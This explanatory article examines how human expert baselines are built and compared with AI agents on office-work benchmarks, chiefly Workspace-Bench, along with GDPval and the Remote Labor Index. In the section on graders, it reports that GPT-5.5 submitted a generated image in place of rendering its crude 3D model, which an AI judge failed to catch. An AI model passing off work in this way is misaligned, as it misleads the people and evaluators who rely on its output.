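# Human expert baselines on complex knowledge work: does expert success hold steady where AI agents decline?

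## What is being compared when experts and agents are given harder tasks?

Researchers who test AI systems on office work often give people the same tasks for comparison. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Workspace-Bench 1.0* with tasks that draw on many files. They reported that human experts scored about as well on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, while AI agents did worse with each increase in difficulty. That pattern is strange if it holds, since one would expect experts to do worse on harder tasks too.

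### Human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks that an AI system attempts, used as a standard of comparison. Without one, a score of 60% means little, because the tasks may be trivial or close to impossible. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. To find where a system falls in the range of human ability, it proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in experimental research, also calls its baseline human performance but sets a much higher standard. It recruited 24 specialists, had at least two of them attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the baseline.

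Human baselines also differ in whether participants may use AI tools (an aided baseline) or must work without them (an unaided baseline). The experts in *Workspace-Bench* could use agents, so their baseline is aided. *TasteVal* falls in between, because its specialists had an AI system to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), many of the capability thresholds now in use refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the expert has AI assistance. Reporting has other gaps. Of the 101 reports audited in *HumanVQA* (2026), all on tests of models that handle both images and text, only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants.

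### Agents and their harnesses

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, opening files and using tools on its own. Strictly, the model cannot do this alone. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, a model takes in text, produces text and stops. It can put out a request to open a spreadsheet, but other software has to do the opening. That software is the harness: it gives the model tools, memory and a working loop, in which it calls the model, runs the requested tool, feeds the result back and decides when to stop. (Some developers keep a separate word, "scaffold", for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. Usage has not settled.)

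An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes the harness as often the binding constraint, with the same model completing longer tasks in a better one. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system but admit to some discomfort, comparing it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. An expert with a search tool and an AI assistant is also a combined system, and some of that system's steadiness may come from the tools.

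### A task spread over several files

In a multi-file task, the worker must combine information from several files, often of different kinds. Suppose a manager asks for one sentence saying whether the department is over its budget and by how much. The folder contains a spreadsheet in which spending adds up to $100,000, including $15,000 for design, and an email from the finance office correcting the design figure to $18,000. It also contains two versions of a budget report, an early draft with a spending limit of $100,000 and a final version with a limit of $105,000.

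| Spending taken from | Limit taken from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet alone | Draft report | Exactly on budget |
| Spreadsheet with the email's correction | Draft report | $3,000 over |
| Spreadsheet alone | Final report | $5,000 under |
| Spreadsheet with the email's correction | Final report | $2,000 under |

Every row comes from accurate reading and subtraction, but only the last is right. To reach it, the worker has to notice that the email applies to one cell of the spreadsheet and that the final report replaces the draft, then combine the corrected total with the current limit. A worker who read each file perfectly but separately could still give any of the wrong answers. Tang and colleagues deliberately planted obstacles like these, including successive versions of one document with names like "report_v1" and "report_final". For each task, their annotators drew a dependency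 graph, whose nodes are the files the task needs and whose edges are the links between them.

### Complexity

Task complexity is how many elements a task has and how strongly they depend on one another. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that no definition is universally accepted, but many researchers who need a countable measure use the work of the organisational psychologist Robert Wood. In *Task complexity*, Wood (1986) divided every task into products (what the worker delivers), required acts, and information cues (the facts the worker has to take into account), and derived three dimensions of complexity from them.

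Component complexity depends on the number of different acts and cues in a task. The budget question involves several departmental figures, a correction, a limit, an addition and a subtraction. If the spreadsheet had forty departments instead of four, component complexity would increase. The worker would have more to read and add, but nothing new to work out about how the files relate to each other.

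Coordinative complexity concerns the relationships among those parts, including their order. The worker must apply the correction before adding and determine which report is current before subtracting. Another email withdrawing the correction would add only one short file, but it would change how the other files affect the answer.

Dynamic complexity arises when circumstances change during the work. If the finance office raises the limit again while a worker is writing the manager's sentence, a worker who has stopped checking the inbox will deliver an outdated answer. Some tests now include such changes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 tasks for agents that operate ordinary desktop software, has ten tasks in which the environment changes midway, for instance when emails or chat messages arrive.

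Counting files or facts can miss most of this. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, argue that complexity depends on how many cues a person must process in parallel. They studied how well 294 university students controlled four simulated systems, each a set of inputs linked to outputs, to find which feature best marked a system's complexity. The largest number of dependencies converging on any single output was a more promising marker than the total number of variables or relationships, both of which were poor ones. This result comes from one kind of laboratory task and may not carry over fully to office work. It does fit the budget example, in which everything converges on one sentence, while a clerk who files four hundred unrelated memos handles far more documents without any such convergence.

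### Difficulty and length

Difficulty is how often a given group of people or systems fails a task, so it depends on who is trying and can be measured only from results. An analyst can work out a task's complexity before anyone has tried it. Beckmann, Birney and Goode (2017), in *Beyond Psychometrics*, warn that treating the two as one leads to circular reasoning, in which a task is complex because people fail it and people fail it because it is complex. Researchers who do this also cannot explain why one person fails a task that another finds easy.

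The budget question might trip up a new employee but hardly slow down a bookkeeper who knows that the finance office always sends its corrections by email. Beckmann and Goode explain that people with relevant prior knowledge can group cues into chunks and skip some of the steps a task was meant to require, so a complex task turns out less difficult than its structure would suggest. Steady expert success therefore does not prove that the tasks were mislabelled. *OSWorld 2.0* also found that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents. When experts and agents are compared, "harder" is therefore unclear unless the comparison specifies for whom or measures the task itself.

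Length is a separate measure, the working time a skilled person needs. The median *OSWorld 2.0* task takes about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the earlier version. Copying the totals from five hundred invoices into a table would take longer than the budget question but is far simpler, because each invoice can be handled separately. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training agents, makes the same distinction using the number of calls to outside software instead of working time. A conceptually simple task may need many calls, as when an agent works through a list, while a conceptually hard one may need very few.

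Length alone can cause failures. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten are right. Someone who gets each sum right 97% of the time will pass about 74% of the time, if the errors are independent. The exercise is harder than a single addition, though it requires the same reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports experiments that isolate this effect in language models. The researchers gave the model the knowledge and plan it needed for a long task, so it only had to carry out the plan, and traced the failures on lengthened simple tasks to execution errors.

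In real office work, longer tasks are usually more complex, and test designers often want them to be. *OSWorld 2.0* required a task's difficulty to come from interdependent steps rather than repetition. This makes the tasks realistic, but when an agent does worse on the longer ones, the result alone doesn't show whether the cause is the extra hours or the extra dependencies between steps.

### Ways of scoring

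The simplest method is to mark the result right or wrong. The manager's sentence passes only if it includes "$2,000 under". This suits questions with one correct answer, but a worker who missed a single email gets the same zero as one who never opened the folder.

For reports, plans and presentations, testers more often use rubrics. A rubric, in the sense that Tang and colleagues give the word in counting theirs, is one yes-or-no requirement against which a judge checks the work. The budget question might have five:

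- the limit comes from the final report
- the design figure is $18,000
- the total is $103,000
- the margin is $2,000 under
- the answer is one sentence long

A worker who overlooks the email would meet the requirements on the limit and the sentence length but fail the rest, scoring 40%. The rubric pass rate is the share of all rubrics, across all tasks, that the submitted work satisfies, so a task with thirty rubrics counts five times as much as a task with six. The rate is also lenient, since it gives 40% to an answer to the budget question that the manager should not use. Tang and colleagues therefore also define a task completion rate, the share of tasks on which the work meets some threshold, such as 80% of the rubrics.

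*OSWorld 2.0*, whose tasks have about 27 checkpoints each, shows how much it matters whether a score counts only finished tasks or gives partial credit. The best agent in its June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit in the same runs.

A side-by-side preference score doesn't require a list of requirements. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built on professional tasks, industry experts compared a model's work with a human professional's and rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as the human's or better. The comparison was meant to be blind, but the blinding was imperfect; one model occasionally referred to itself by name. This kind of score cannot show whether people hold steady on harder tasks, because the human work is the standard of comparison and has no score of its own. If a model wins less often on complex tasks,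 its work may have got worse or the professionals' work may have got better.

### Flat and falling lines

On a graph of score against task complexity, with one line for experts and one for agents, a line is flat if the group's score stays about the same as tasks become more complex, and falling if the score drops. A group that scores 30% at every level has a flat line, even though its scores are low. Experts can also lead without having a flat line. They might stay twenty points ahead while both lines fall at the same rate, in which case complexity lowers both groups' scores equally. The claim about *Workspace-Bench* is that the slopes differ, with the gap widening as tasks become more complex.

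The comparison depends on how task difficulty is measured. Most tests only sort tasks into their own tiers, such as Easy, Medium and Hard, and the step from Easy to Medium may not be as big as the step from Medium to Hard. If testers assigned the tiers by how often agents failed the tasks, agents' success would fall from tier to tier by construction, and human success would tend to look steadier in comparison. It is safer to rate tasks by their own properties. Zhou and colleagues do something close to this for language models. They rate each test question on 18 scales of demand, from 0 to 5 and above, using written criteria that do not depend on how any particular system performs, and then plot a model's success against the level of demand. Figliè and colleagues applied a similar approach to people, giving 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks that required progressively more cues and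 acts. Participants reported less mental workload with a chat interface than with a dashboard, but the difference shrank as the tasks grew more complex, which a single average would have hidden.

The scoring method can also affect whether success appears to decline as tasks get more complex. Suppose a worker satisfies any given rubric 95% of the time, whatever the task, and more complex tasks have more rubrics. The worker's rubric pass rate stays at 95%, but the chance of satisfying every rubric, if misses are independent, is about 60% on a task with ten rubrics and about 21% on a task with thirty.

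## What did Workspace-Bench find about experts and agents?

Tang and colleagues gave the same 100 tasks to 20 human experts and to AI agents. The experts, who could use agents as assistants, satisfied 80.7% of the rubrics. Agents working alone satisfied between 30% and 68%, depending on the model and harness, and most did clearly worse on tasks labelled Hard than on those labelled Easy. The paper reports scores by difficulty tier for 28 pairings of a model with a harness, but only one overall score and a short description for the experts.

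### The workspaces and the tasks

The tasks take place in five simulated workspaces, each a set of folders belonging to one worker at an internet company. Three of the workers are managers, responsible for operations, logistics and a product, and the other two are a researcher and a backend developer. Together, the workspaces contain 20,476 files of 74 types. The team wrote a profile of each worker and had AI agents generate a matching folder structure, including some redundant folders and ambiguous names. A crawler then filled the folders with public papers, code, spreadsheets and slides. Language models added the material that connects such files in real offices, such as an email discussing a paper or notes from a meeting about a design document. Finally, domain experts checked that the result was plausible.

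The tasks began with an internal questionnaire in which respondents described work they did. Experts reduced the answers to 154 scenarios, and 25 annotators, matched to the five jobs, turned these into 388 tasks, spending more than three hours on each on average. For every task, the annotator wrote the request, a reference answer and the rubrics, and drew the dependency graph. The requests deliberately leave out which files matter. An average task needs 4.7 files and an average workspace has 4,095, so a worker has to do a lot of searching before starting the analysis.

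In a sample record from OpenDataBox, which hosts the benchmark's dataset page, the logistics manager wants the contents of four files combined into a manual for hosting an event. The task is labeled "medium", and one of its rubrics asks whether the section on the warm-up and opening is complete. Its dependency graph includes an arrow from a host's script to the finished manual, so an edge can link a source file to the deliverable that depends on it, as well as link two source files.

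Running all 388 tasks is expensive, so the team also selected 100 of them as Workspace-Bench-Lite, which has the same mix of jobs, tiers and skills and costs about 70% less to run. Both the agents and the experts worked on the Lite set.

### Easy, Medium and Hard

Annotators assigned the tiers according to the skills a task calls for:

- Easy tasks require only exploring the folders and using the files that supply material for the result.
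- Medium tasks mainly require understanding how the contents of files relate, and using supporting files that give context.
- Hard tasks require connecting different formats, such as a chart on a slide and the spreadsheet behind it, and tracing which version of a document came from which.

Of the 388 tasks, 14% are Easy, 53% Medium and 33% Hard. The annotators set these labels while writing the tasks, so the agents' decline on harder tasks is not a result of how the labels were assigned.

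This rule is not entirely clear, because elsewhere the paper bases difficulty on the number of steps a task takes and the complexity of its "collaboration types", without explaining how the two definitions fit together. They could easily give the same task different ratings. A long run of simple steps might use only Easy skills, and choosing between two versions of a report counts as Hard but takes few steps.

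The team also grouped the tasks by the number of edges in their dependency graphs: 34% have up to two edges, 37% have three to five and 29% have six or more. These shares don't match those of the three tiers, so the groupings differ. Edge count is closer to what Wood called coordinative complexity, since it counts links between files. Plotting scores against it would test more directly whether experts cope better with related files, but the comparison of experts and agents uses the tiers.

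The safer conclusion is only that the tiers track difficulty for agents. Tang and colleagues treat the agents' decline as strong evidence that the tiers are sound, but by the same reasoning, the experts' steady scores would be evidence that they are not.

### How the grading worked

The 388 tasks have 7,399 rubrics, between 6 and 30 per task. About 55% concern the result, such as whether a total is right. Another 25% are basic checks on file names, formats and locations. The remaining 20% concern whether the worker's process was sound. To limit disputes, an AI pipeline rewrote vague criteria as specific ones. For example, "Is the calculation correct?" became a question about whether the final value equals a particular number. Human experts then cross-checked the rubrics.

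An AI judge, using the language model Seed-2.0-Lite, did the grading. It received the agent's output, the input files, the rubrics and a log of the agent's actions, and marked each rubric as passed or failed with a written reason. Its instructions required it to fail any rubric it could not find support for, but to accept small rounding differences and to overlook a wrong file name if the content was right.

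### One Hard task

In one of the Hard tasks, the worker must give the logistics manager a workable plan for the second half of the year and update the tracker of unfinished modules. This requires combining four files: an administrative blueprint, an annual plan, an existing plan for the second half and a record of which modules are complete. If the existing half-year plan schedules work on a module that the record lists as finished, for example, a worker who reads only that plan will get both deliverables wrong.

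The task has 19 rubrics. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed 16 of them (84%) in the harness OpenClaw, 8 (42%) in DeepAgent and 4 (21%) in Hermes. Only the OpenClaw result would count as a completed task at a threshold of 80%. None of the other four models in the comparison passed more than 8 rubrics in any harness.

Another Hard task, which also needs four files, is to write a report on how cancer mortality differs between urban and rural areas and between men and women. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 20 of the 21 rubrics on this task in all three harnesses, compared with at most 5 of 19 on the logistics plan. An average for the Hard tier therefore combines tasks with very different pass rates.

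Some of the failures also look more like breakdowns than poor reasoning. On a third Hard task, a global product strategy drawn from nine files, the model MiniMax-M2.7 passed 22 of 25 rubrics in Hermes and none in OpenClaw. Two of the 25 are basic checks, such as format and location, so a score of zero suggests that the run produced no usable file. If such breakdowns are more common on Hard tasks, they account for some of the agents' decline.

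### How far the agents fell

In the paper's main text, the agents' average rubric pass rate falls from 55.2% on Easy tasks to 47.1% on Medium and 38.0% on Hard. Another version of the paper, with a somewhat different set of models, gives 51.4%, 46.0% and 35.7%. Averaging the rows of an appendix table that covers 28 pairings (seven models in four harnesses) gives 60.0%, 50.8% and 41.1%. The overall level depends on which agents are included, but the drop from Easy to Hard is more stable, at 16 to 19 points in all three cases.

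Individual pairings vary much more. All 28 scored lower on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, but the drop ranges from less than half a point to 34 points.

| Harness and model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Easy to Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 52.9% | 52.7% | −0.4 |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 49.0% | 36.6% | −29.3 |
| DeepAgent, GLM-5.1 | 63.0% | 62.5% | 61.6% | −1.4 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.1 | 72.8% | 58.8% | 53.0% | −19.8 |
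| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 67.3% | 62.5% | −17.5 |
| Hermes, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9% | 32.0% | 17.0% | −30.9 |

Two of these agents score nearly the same on every tier. The other version of the paper also has two: DeepAgent with GLM-5.1 again (59.2%, 61.9% and 60.5%) and Hermes with Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-Plus (51.8%, 50.4% and 51.3%). Steady performance across the tiers is therefore not unique to people. GPT-5.4 in Claude Code hardly varied between tiers, but it failed nearly half the rubrics.

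In the appendix table, the two agents whose scores stay roughly flat from Easy to Hard tasks do so partly because they score lower on Easy tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 13 points lower on Easy tasks in Claude Code than in Hermes, but 16 points higher on Hard tasks. GLM-5.1 shows the same pattern, with smaller differences, in DeepAgent compared with Hermes. Since the model is the same in each comparison, how much scores change with difficulty can't depend on the model alone.

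In the appendix table, the gap between a given model's best and worst harness averages about 16 points on both Easy and Hard tasks. These results don't support the argument by Tang and colleagues that the harness matters little on Easy tasks, where the model's own ability dominates, and much more on Hard ones.

The Easy scores are also the least reliable. If Lite keeps the full set's proportions, it has about 14 Easy tasks, so one task going from complete failure to complete success would raise the Easy average by roughly seven points. The overall drop appears across so many agents that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but how steeply any one agent's scores fall is much less certain.

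On Easy tasks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw, satisfied 80.0% of the rubrics, close to the experts' 80.7% across all tasks. Its rubric pass rate across the whole Lite set was 67.7%, but this overstates how much work it finished, since it met at least 70% of the rubrics on 51 of the 100 tasks and all of them on 24. No such counts exist for the experts, so it is unclear whether they completed most tasks perfectly and failed a few, or missed a few requirements on nearly every task.

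Taking more turns did not reliably improve an agent's score. The average agent took 36.6 turns per task, where a turn is one round of calling the model or a tool. Claude Opus 4.7 took nearly 60 in DeepAgent and scored 55.9%, about ten points lower than in Hermes, where it took fewer turns. The researchers saw agents with weaker models repeat tool calls that did not work, or continue further with a wrong approach after an error. Most agents did better in the developer's and researcher's workspaces, where much of the work involves code or structured data, than in the product manager's and operations manager's workspaces.

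### Finding the files and linking them

To check whether an agent found the right files and connected them properly, the judge reconstructs a dependency graph from the log of the agent's actions and compares it with the annotator's graph.

The comparison uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's items that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that the agent includes). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Node F1 scores the files, and edge F1 scores the links between them.

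For the budget question, the correct graph has four nodes (the spreadsheet, the correcting email, the final report and the answer) and three edges, one from each source to the answer. Suppose an agent opens the spreadsheet, the email and the outdated draft report, then writes its answer from the spreadsheet and the draft.

- **Nodes:** the agent has four, and three are correct. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so node F1 is 75%.
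- **Edges:** the agent has two, from the spreadsheet and from the draft, and only the first is correct. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3, so edge F1 is 40%.

The agent found most of the right files but still told the manager that the department was exactly on budget. It had read the email but did not use it, and this failure shows up far more clearly in edge F1 than in node F1.

The agents in the study scored much lower on edge F1 than on node F1. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents find it harder to understand how files relate than to identify which files are relevant. By contrast, the researchers credit the human experts with understanding these relationships.

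However, the grading rules probably exaggerate the difference. The judge could count a file as found if it appeared anywhere in the log, even in a list. To count an edge, the judge needed a log entry showing that the agent read one file and wrote the other, or a clear chain of file operations between them. If an agent read five files and then wrote a report, the judge had to leave out the edge for any file that the log didn't link to the writing, so some agents must have lost credit for connections they made.

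Some agents scored high on both the nodes and edges of their graphs but still had a low rubric pass rate. The researchers attribute this mostly to the agents using the files poorly after finding them.

The researchers sorted the errors behind failed rubrics into five types: missing content, reasoning errors (such as wrong sums or wrong associations), breaches of constraints such as file naming, format errors and process errors. Across the agents as a whole, missing content and reasoning errors made up the majority, while format and process errors were rare.

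Of the six skills compared, agents generally did worst at understanding mixed formats and tracing versions. DeepAgent with GLM-5.1, for example, met at least 70% of the rubrics on nearly half the tasks that involve exploring folders, but on only about 30% of those that involve mixed formats. These two skills define the Hard tier, so the low scores on Hard tasks and on these skills are largely the same finding. Neither shows whether agents struggle because of the kind of skill or the amount of complexity.

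### The experts

The 20 experts received only the task instructions and the workspace files. Tang and colleagues report that the experts did much better than the agents in every tier, and that the experts' pass rate showed no "significant degradation" as the tasks became more complex.

The paper's text and tables do not give the experts' score for any tier, and the project website has no figures by tier. The website does state that the gap between people and agents grows in workspaces with more hidden dependencies and denser file graphs, but it gives no numbers for this.

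This is compatible with quite different results. With the full set's mix of tiers, experts who scored 81% on Easy tasks, 81% on Medium and 80% on Hard would average about 80.7%, and so would experts who scored 86%, 81% and 78%. The second group declines by eight points from Easy to Hard, more than the 5.5 points Claude Opus 4.7 lost in Hermes. With only about 14 Easy tasks, a decline of that size might well not be statistically significant, and the researchers do not describe a test.

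Workspace-Bench attributes the experts' stability to an "inherent ability to discern underlying relationships among heterogeneous files" and use them flexibly. It adds that experts' capacity for thinking and planning naturally meets the demands of the hardest tasks. This hypothesis is reasonable, and research on expert memory and reasoning bears on it, but the study did not test it. The experts have no node or edge scores, so nobody knows whether they identified more of the links than the agents did. One possible test is to give both groups the dependency graph before they start. If the experts' advantage is seeing the links, the agents should then catch up on Hard tasks, and the experts should gain little.

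The experts' use of agents makes the explanation harder to assess. The abstract calls 80.7% "the human result", but the heading of the relevant finding refers to experts "collaborating with agents", and another version of the paper uses the more accurate label "human+tool". Workspace-Bench does not state which agents the experts used or how much of the work they handed over, and no group worked without AI. The score could reflect experts doing most of the work themselves or correcting drafts that agents had written. There is also no record of how long the experts took. They could have found Hard tasks much harder but kept the same score by spending, for example, three times as long on them.

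It is also unclear how the process rubrics, which make up about a fifth of the total, applied to people. The judge assessed an agent's process from a log of its actions, but a person leaves no equivalent log unless someone records their work. If the judge had failed all of these rubrics for lack of evidence, the experts could have scored at most about 80%, even with perfect work on everything else, so that almost certainly did not happen. If it passed all of them automatically, the experts satisfied about 76% of the rest. The team may also have excluded these rubrics or had people assess them.

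Some of the experts may also have helped construct the tasks. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank a single data annotation team, naming 26 people, for constructing the tasks and "conducting the human baseline testing". The study had 25 annotators and 20 experts, so if the list covers everyone in both groups, at least 19 people belonged to both. But "conducting" could mean organising the test instead of taking it, and the experts may not be on the list. The researchers do not say whether anyone attempted tasks they had written themselves. Even an annotator who attempted only other people's tasks might already know the folders, which would be a real advantage in a workspace of several thousand files.

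### Scores since the paper

In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, published the newest scores from a model developer, covering its own models and three competitors.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 61.4% |

All five are at least 12 points below the experts' 80.7%, and no published score has passed it. AnotherWrapper's *Workspace Bench Leaderboard* (2026) ranked Qwen3.8 Max first that month, but it included only one other model, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Turbo, at 54.7%. In Qwen's own table, Claude Fable 5 is a point ahead of Qwen3.8 Max.

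These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because Qwen does not specify the harness, the judge or the set of tasks, though it describes its test conditions for many other benchmarks. In the original study, changing the harness alone moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by almost 12 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores of Qwen's five models. The scores cannot yet be independently verified through Workspace-Bench, which has not opened its process for checking submitted results, according to its methodology page. Qwen also gives only overall scores, with no figures for Easy, Medium and Hard tasks, so it is unknown whether these newer models' scores still fall as much on the hardest tasks.

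## How are expert baselines made for long professional tasks?

Tang and colleagues had 20 experts attempt the same tasks as the agents and scored the results with rubrics. This gets expensive when a task takes a person days, so many testers of professional work either ask graders whether the AI's work is as good as an expert's existing work or record only how many hours experts need. People call all of these human baselines, but only scores for people's own attempts can show whether people do worse on harder tasks.

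### Who takes part, and how many

OpenAI's *GDPval* required its experts to have at least four years' experience in their occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The experts averaged 14 years of experience. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 people with verified accounts on the job platform Upwork for *Remote Labor Index*, a test built from freelance projects. These freelancers averaged 89 previous jobs and 2,341 hours on the platform, a little over a year of full-time work, though many had presumably worked elsewhere too.

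Selecting experts more strictly tends to raise the human score, and so does matching them closely to the task. For example, a tax accountant will probably do better on a tax return than on a payroll problem.

Testers also select people after the work has started. *HumanVQA* ran an experiment in which 153 people answered questions about pictures. The task is far from professional work, but the experiment measured the effects of several design choices under controlled conditions. The researchers excluded people who could not finish the session in time, and nobody they kept had failed more than two of eight attention checks. Such rules remove careless answers, which raises the score. On long tasks, they could also remove people who gave up because the work was too hard, which would hide failures that a baseline should count.

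A score is more reliable when more people attempt each task. *HumanVQA* had a median of six online answers per question under each viewing condition, whereas *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index have one piece of human work per task. With only one attempt, it is impossible to tell whether a poor result came from a hard task or from an expert performing below their usual level.

The way testers combine attempts can also change the score. Suppose each expert independently has a 60% chance of passing a task. The average score is 60%, but the majority verdict of three experts is right about 65% of the time, and the better of two attempts passes 84% of the time. *TasteVal* took the best attempt at each task, so it set a higher bar than an average would have.

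### Pay, time and tools

Weak incentives probably lower human scores, because a participant who earns a flat fee whatever the result has little reason to double-check their work. Most of the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had a stronger incentive because they originally did the work for clients, who could complain or refuse to hire them again. The average price of that work was about $633, and the freelancers later received $41 on average for handing over a past project. They may also have offered their better projects, which would raise the standard further.

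Time limits lower scores, especially on long tasks. If the limit is eight hours and a typical expert needs ten, most experts will fail because they run out of time. Even on picture questions, people in *HumanVQA* scored 8.8 points higher with unlimited viewing time than when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds. When a baseline uses professionals' finished work as the standard, those professionals had whatever time the original job allowed. The *GDPval* experts reported spending an average of 404 minutes per task on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released.

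Tools other than AI also affect human scores. On V\*, a test of small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is about 99%. Under the best conditions in *HumanVQA*, people got only 61% on a sample of the same questions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the published score covers the whole test in its original format. But participants in *HumanVQA* saw each picture at a fixed size, and the researchers suspect that some details were too small to make out. They recommend letting people zoom in on such questions or labelling the human score as limited by the display. An office worker without a search function would be at a similar disadvantage in a folder of several thousand files.

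### Instructions

In *HumanVQA*, reading the question before seeing the picture raised accuracy by 5.2 points for people who could look at their own pace, but by only 1.8 points for those who saw it only briefly. Question format had a larger effect, with human accuracy 16 to 21 points higher when questions had two possible answers instead of the original two to five. Part of this gain comes from lucky guesses, since a guess between two answers is right half the time.

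In both *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index, the professional who produced the human work also supplied the request. That person had often done the job for a real employer or client and knew things that the written request might leave out. Another expert given only the request and the files would probably do somewhat worse.

No one has measured that difference for people in these tests, but OpenAI ran a similar experiment with GPT-5. It shortened the *GDPval* requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

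The full requests are unusually complete. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in both tests as well defined and relatively self-contained. The Workspace-Bench requests don't specify which files matter, which makes them harder for both people and agents.

### Graders

*GDPval* used graders from the same occupation as the task, who spent more than an hour on the average comparison but agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed a sample of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, about 23% of their ratings put the model's work ahead. Such disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, so experts' work would lose some comparisons even if it were better every time.

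The Remote Labor Index uses a majority vote among three evaluators to judge each project. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still look unprofessional, especially in design. They switched to an overall judgment of whether a reasonable client would accept the work as what they had commissioned and whether it met the brief as well as the freelancer's version. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge projects that had taken freelancers an average of 28.9 hours. That is enough time to notice a missing file or a video that stops after eight seconds, but evaluators might miss a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet.

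The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work becomes more complex.

AI graders are cheaper but can be badly wrong about new models. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, describes one such failure in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its researchers built an AI judge and tuned it until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' rate for earlier models, then tried it on two newer models.

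| Model | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and submitted a realistic picture from an image generator instead of rendering the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges cannot yet reliably operate that kind of software. The AI judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order. Nobody tested how it would score human work, so it is unclear whether it would favour or penalise experts.

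### People who attempt the same tasks

When people and AI systems attempt the same tasks under the same rules, testers can break down both sets of scores by any property of the task, including complexity. The results still depend on the rules. On the same questions in *HumanVQA*, 13 of the 20 models outscored people who had only glimpsed the picture, but only six outscored people who had read the question first and taken their time.

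Picture questions take seconds, so the researchers could collect more than 35,000 answers. One new attempt at each of the 220 released *GDPval* tasks would take experts nearly 1,500 hours and cost about $79,000 at OpenAI's estimate of $361 per task. That estimate uses median wages, which are probably too low for such experienced people. Six attempts per task, to match the picture experiment, would take almost 9,000 hours and cost about $477,000.

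### Expert work as the standard

*GDPval* avoids this cost by using each piece of expert work many times. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each with a request, any files it needs and the expert's own finished work. Graders see the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, which they rank. For its main results, OpenAI had each model attempt each of the 220 released tasks three times and had three graders judge each attempt, giving nine comparisons per model on each task.

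The best model won or tied 47.6% of the time when the test came out in September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Results for newer models are harder to find. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) don't include the test, although the company's economists still used it in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) to study which models businesses choose.

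A score of 84.9% means that graders preferred the expert's work in about 15% of comparisons and rated the model's work as good or better in the rest. Ties count for both sides, so two equally good workers would each score 55% if 10% of comparisons were ties. By this measure, the newest of these models do much better than the experts whose work serves as the standard.

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents' work with freelancers' work on 240 projects, including architecture, animation, product design and audio work. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' public leaderboard,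 *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, shows the same ranking but gives no confidence intervals.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a slightly higher rate for Claude Fable 5, 16.1%. That figure covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If the model had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest so far.

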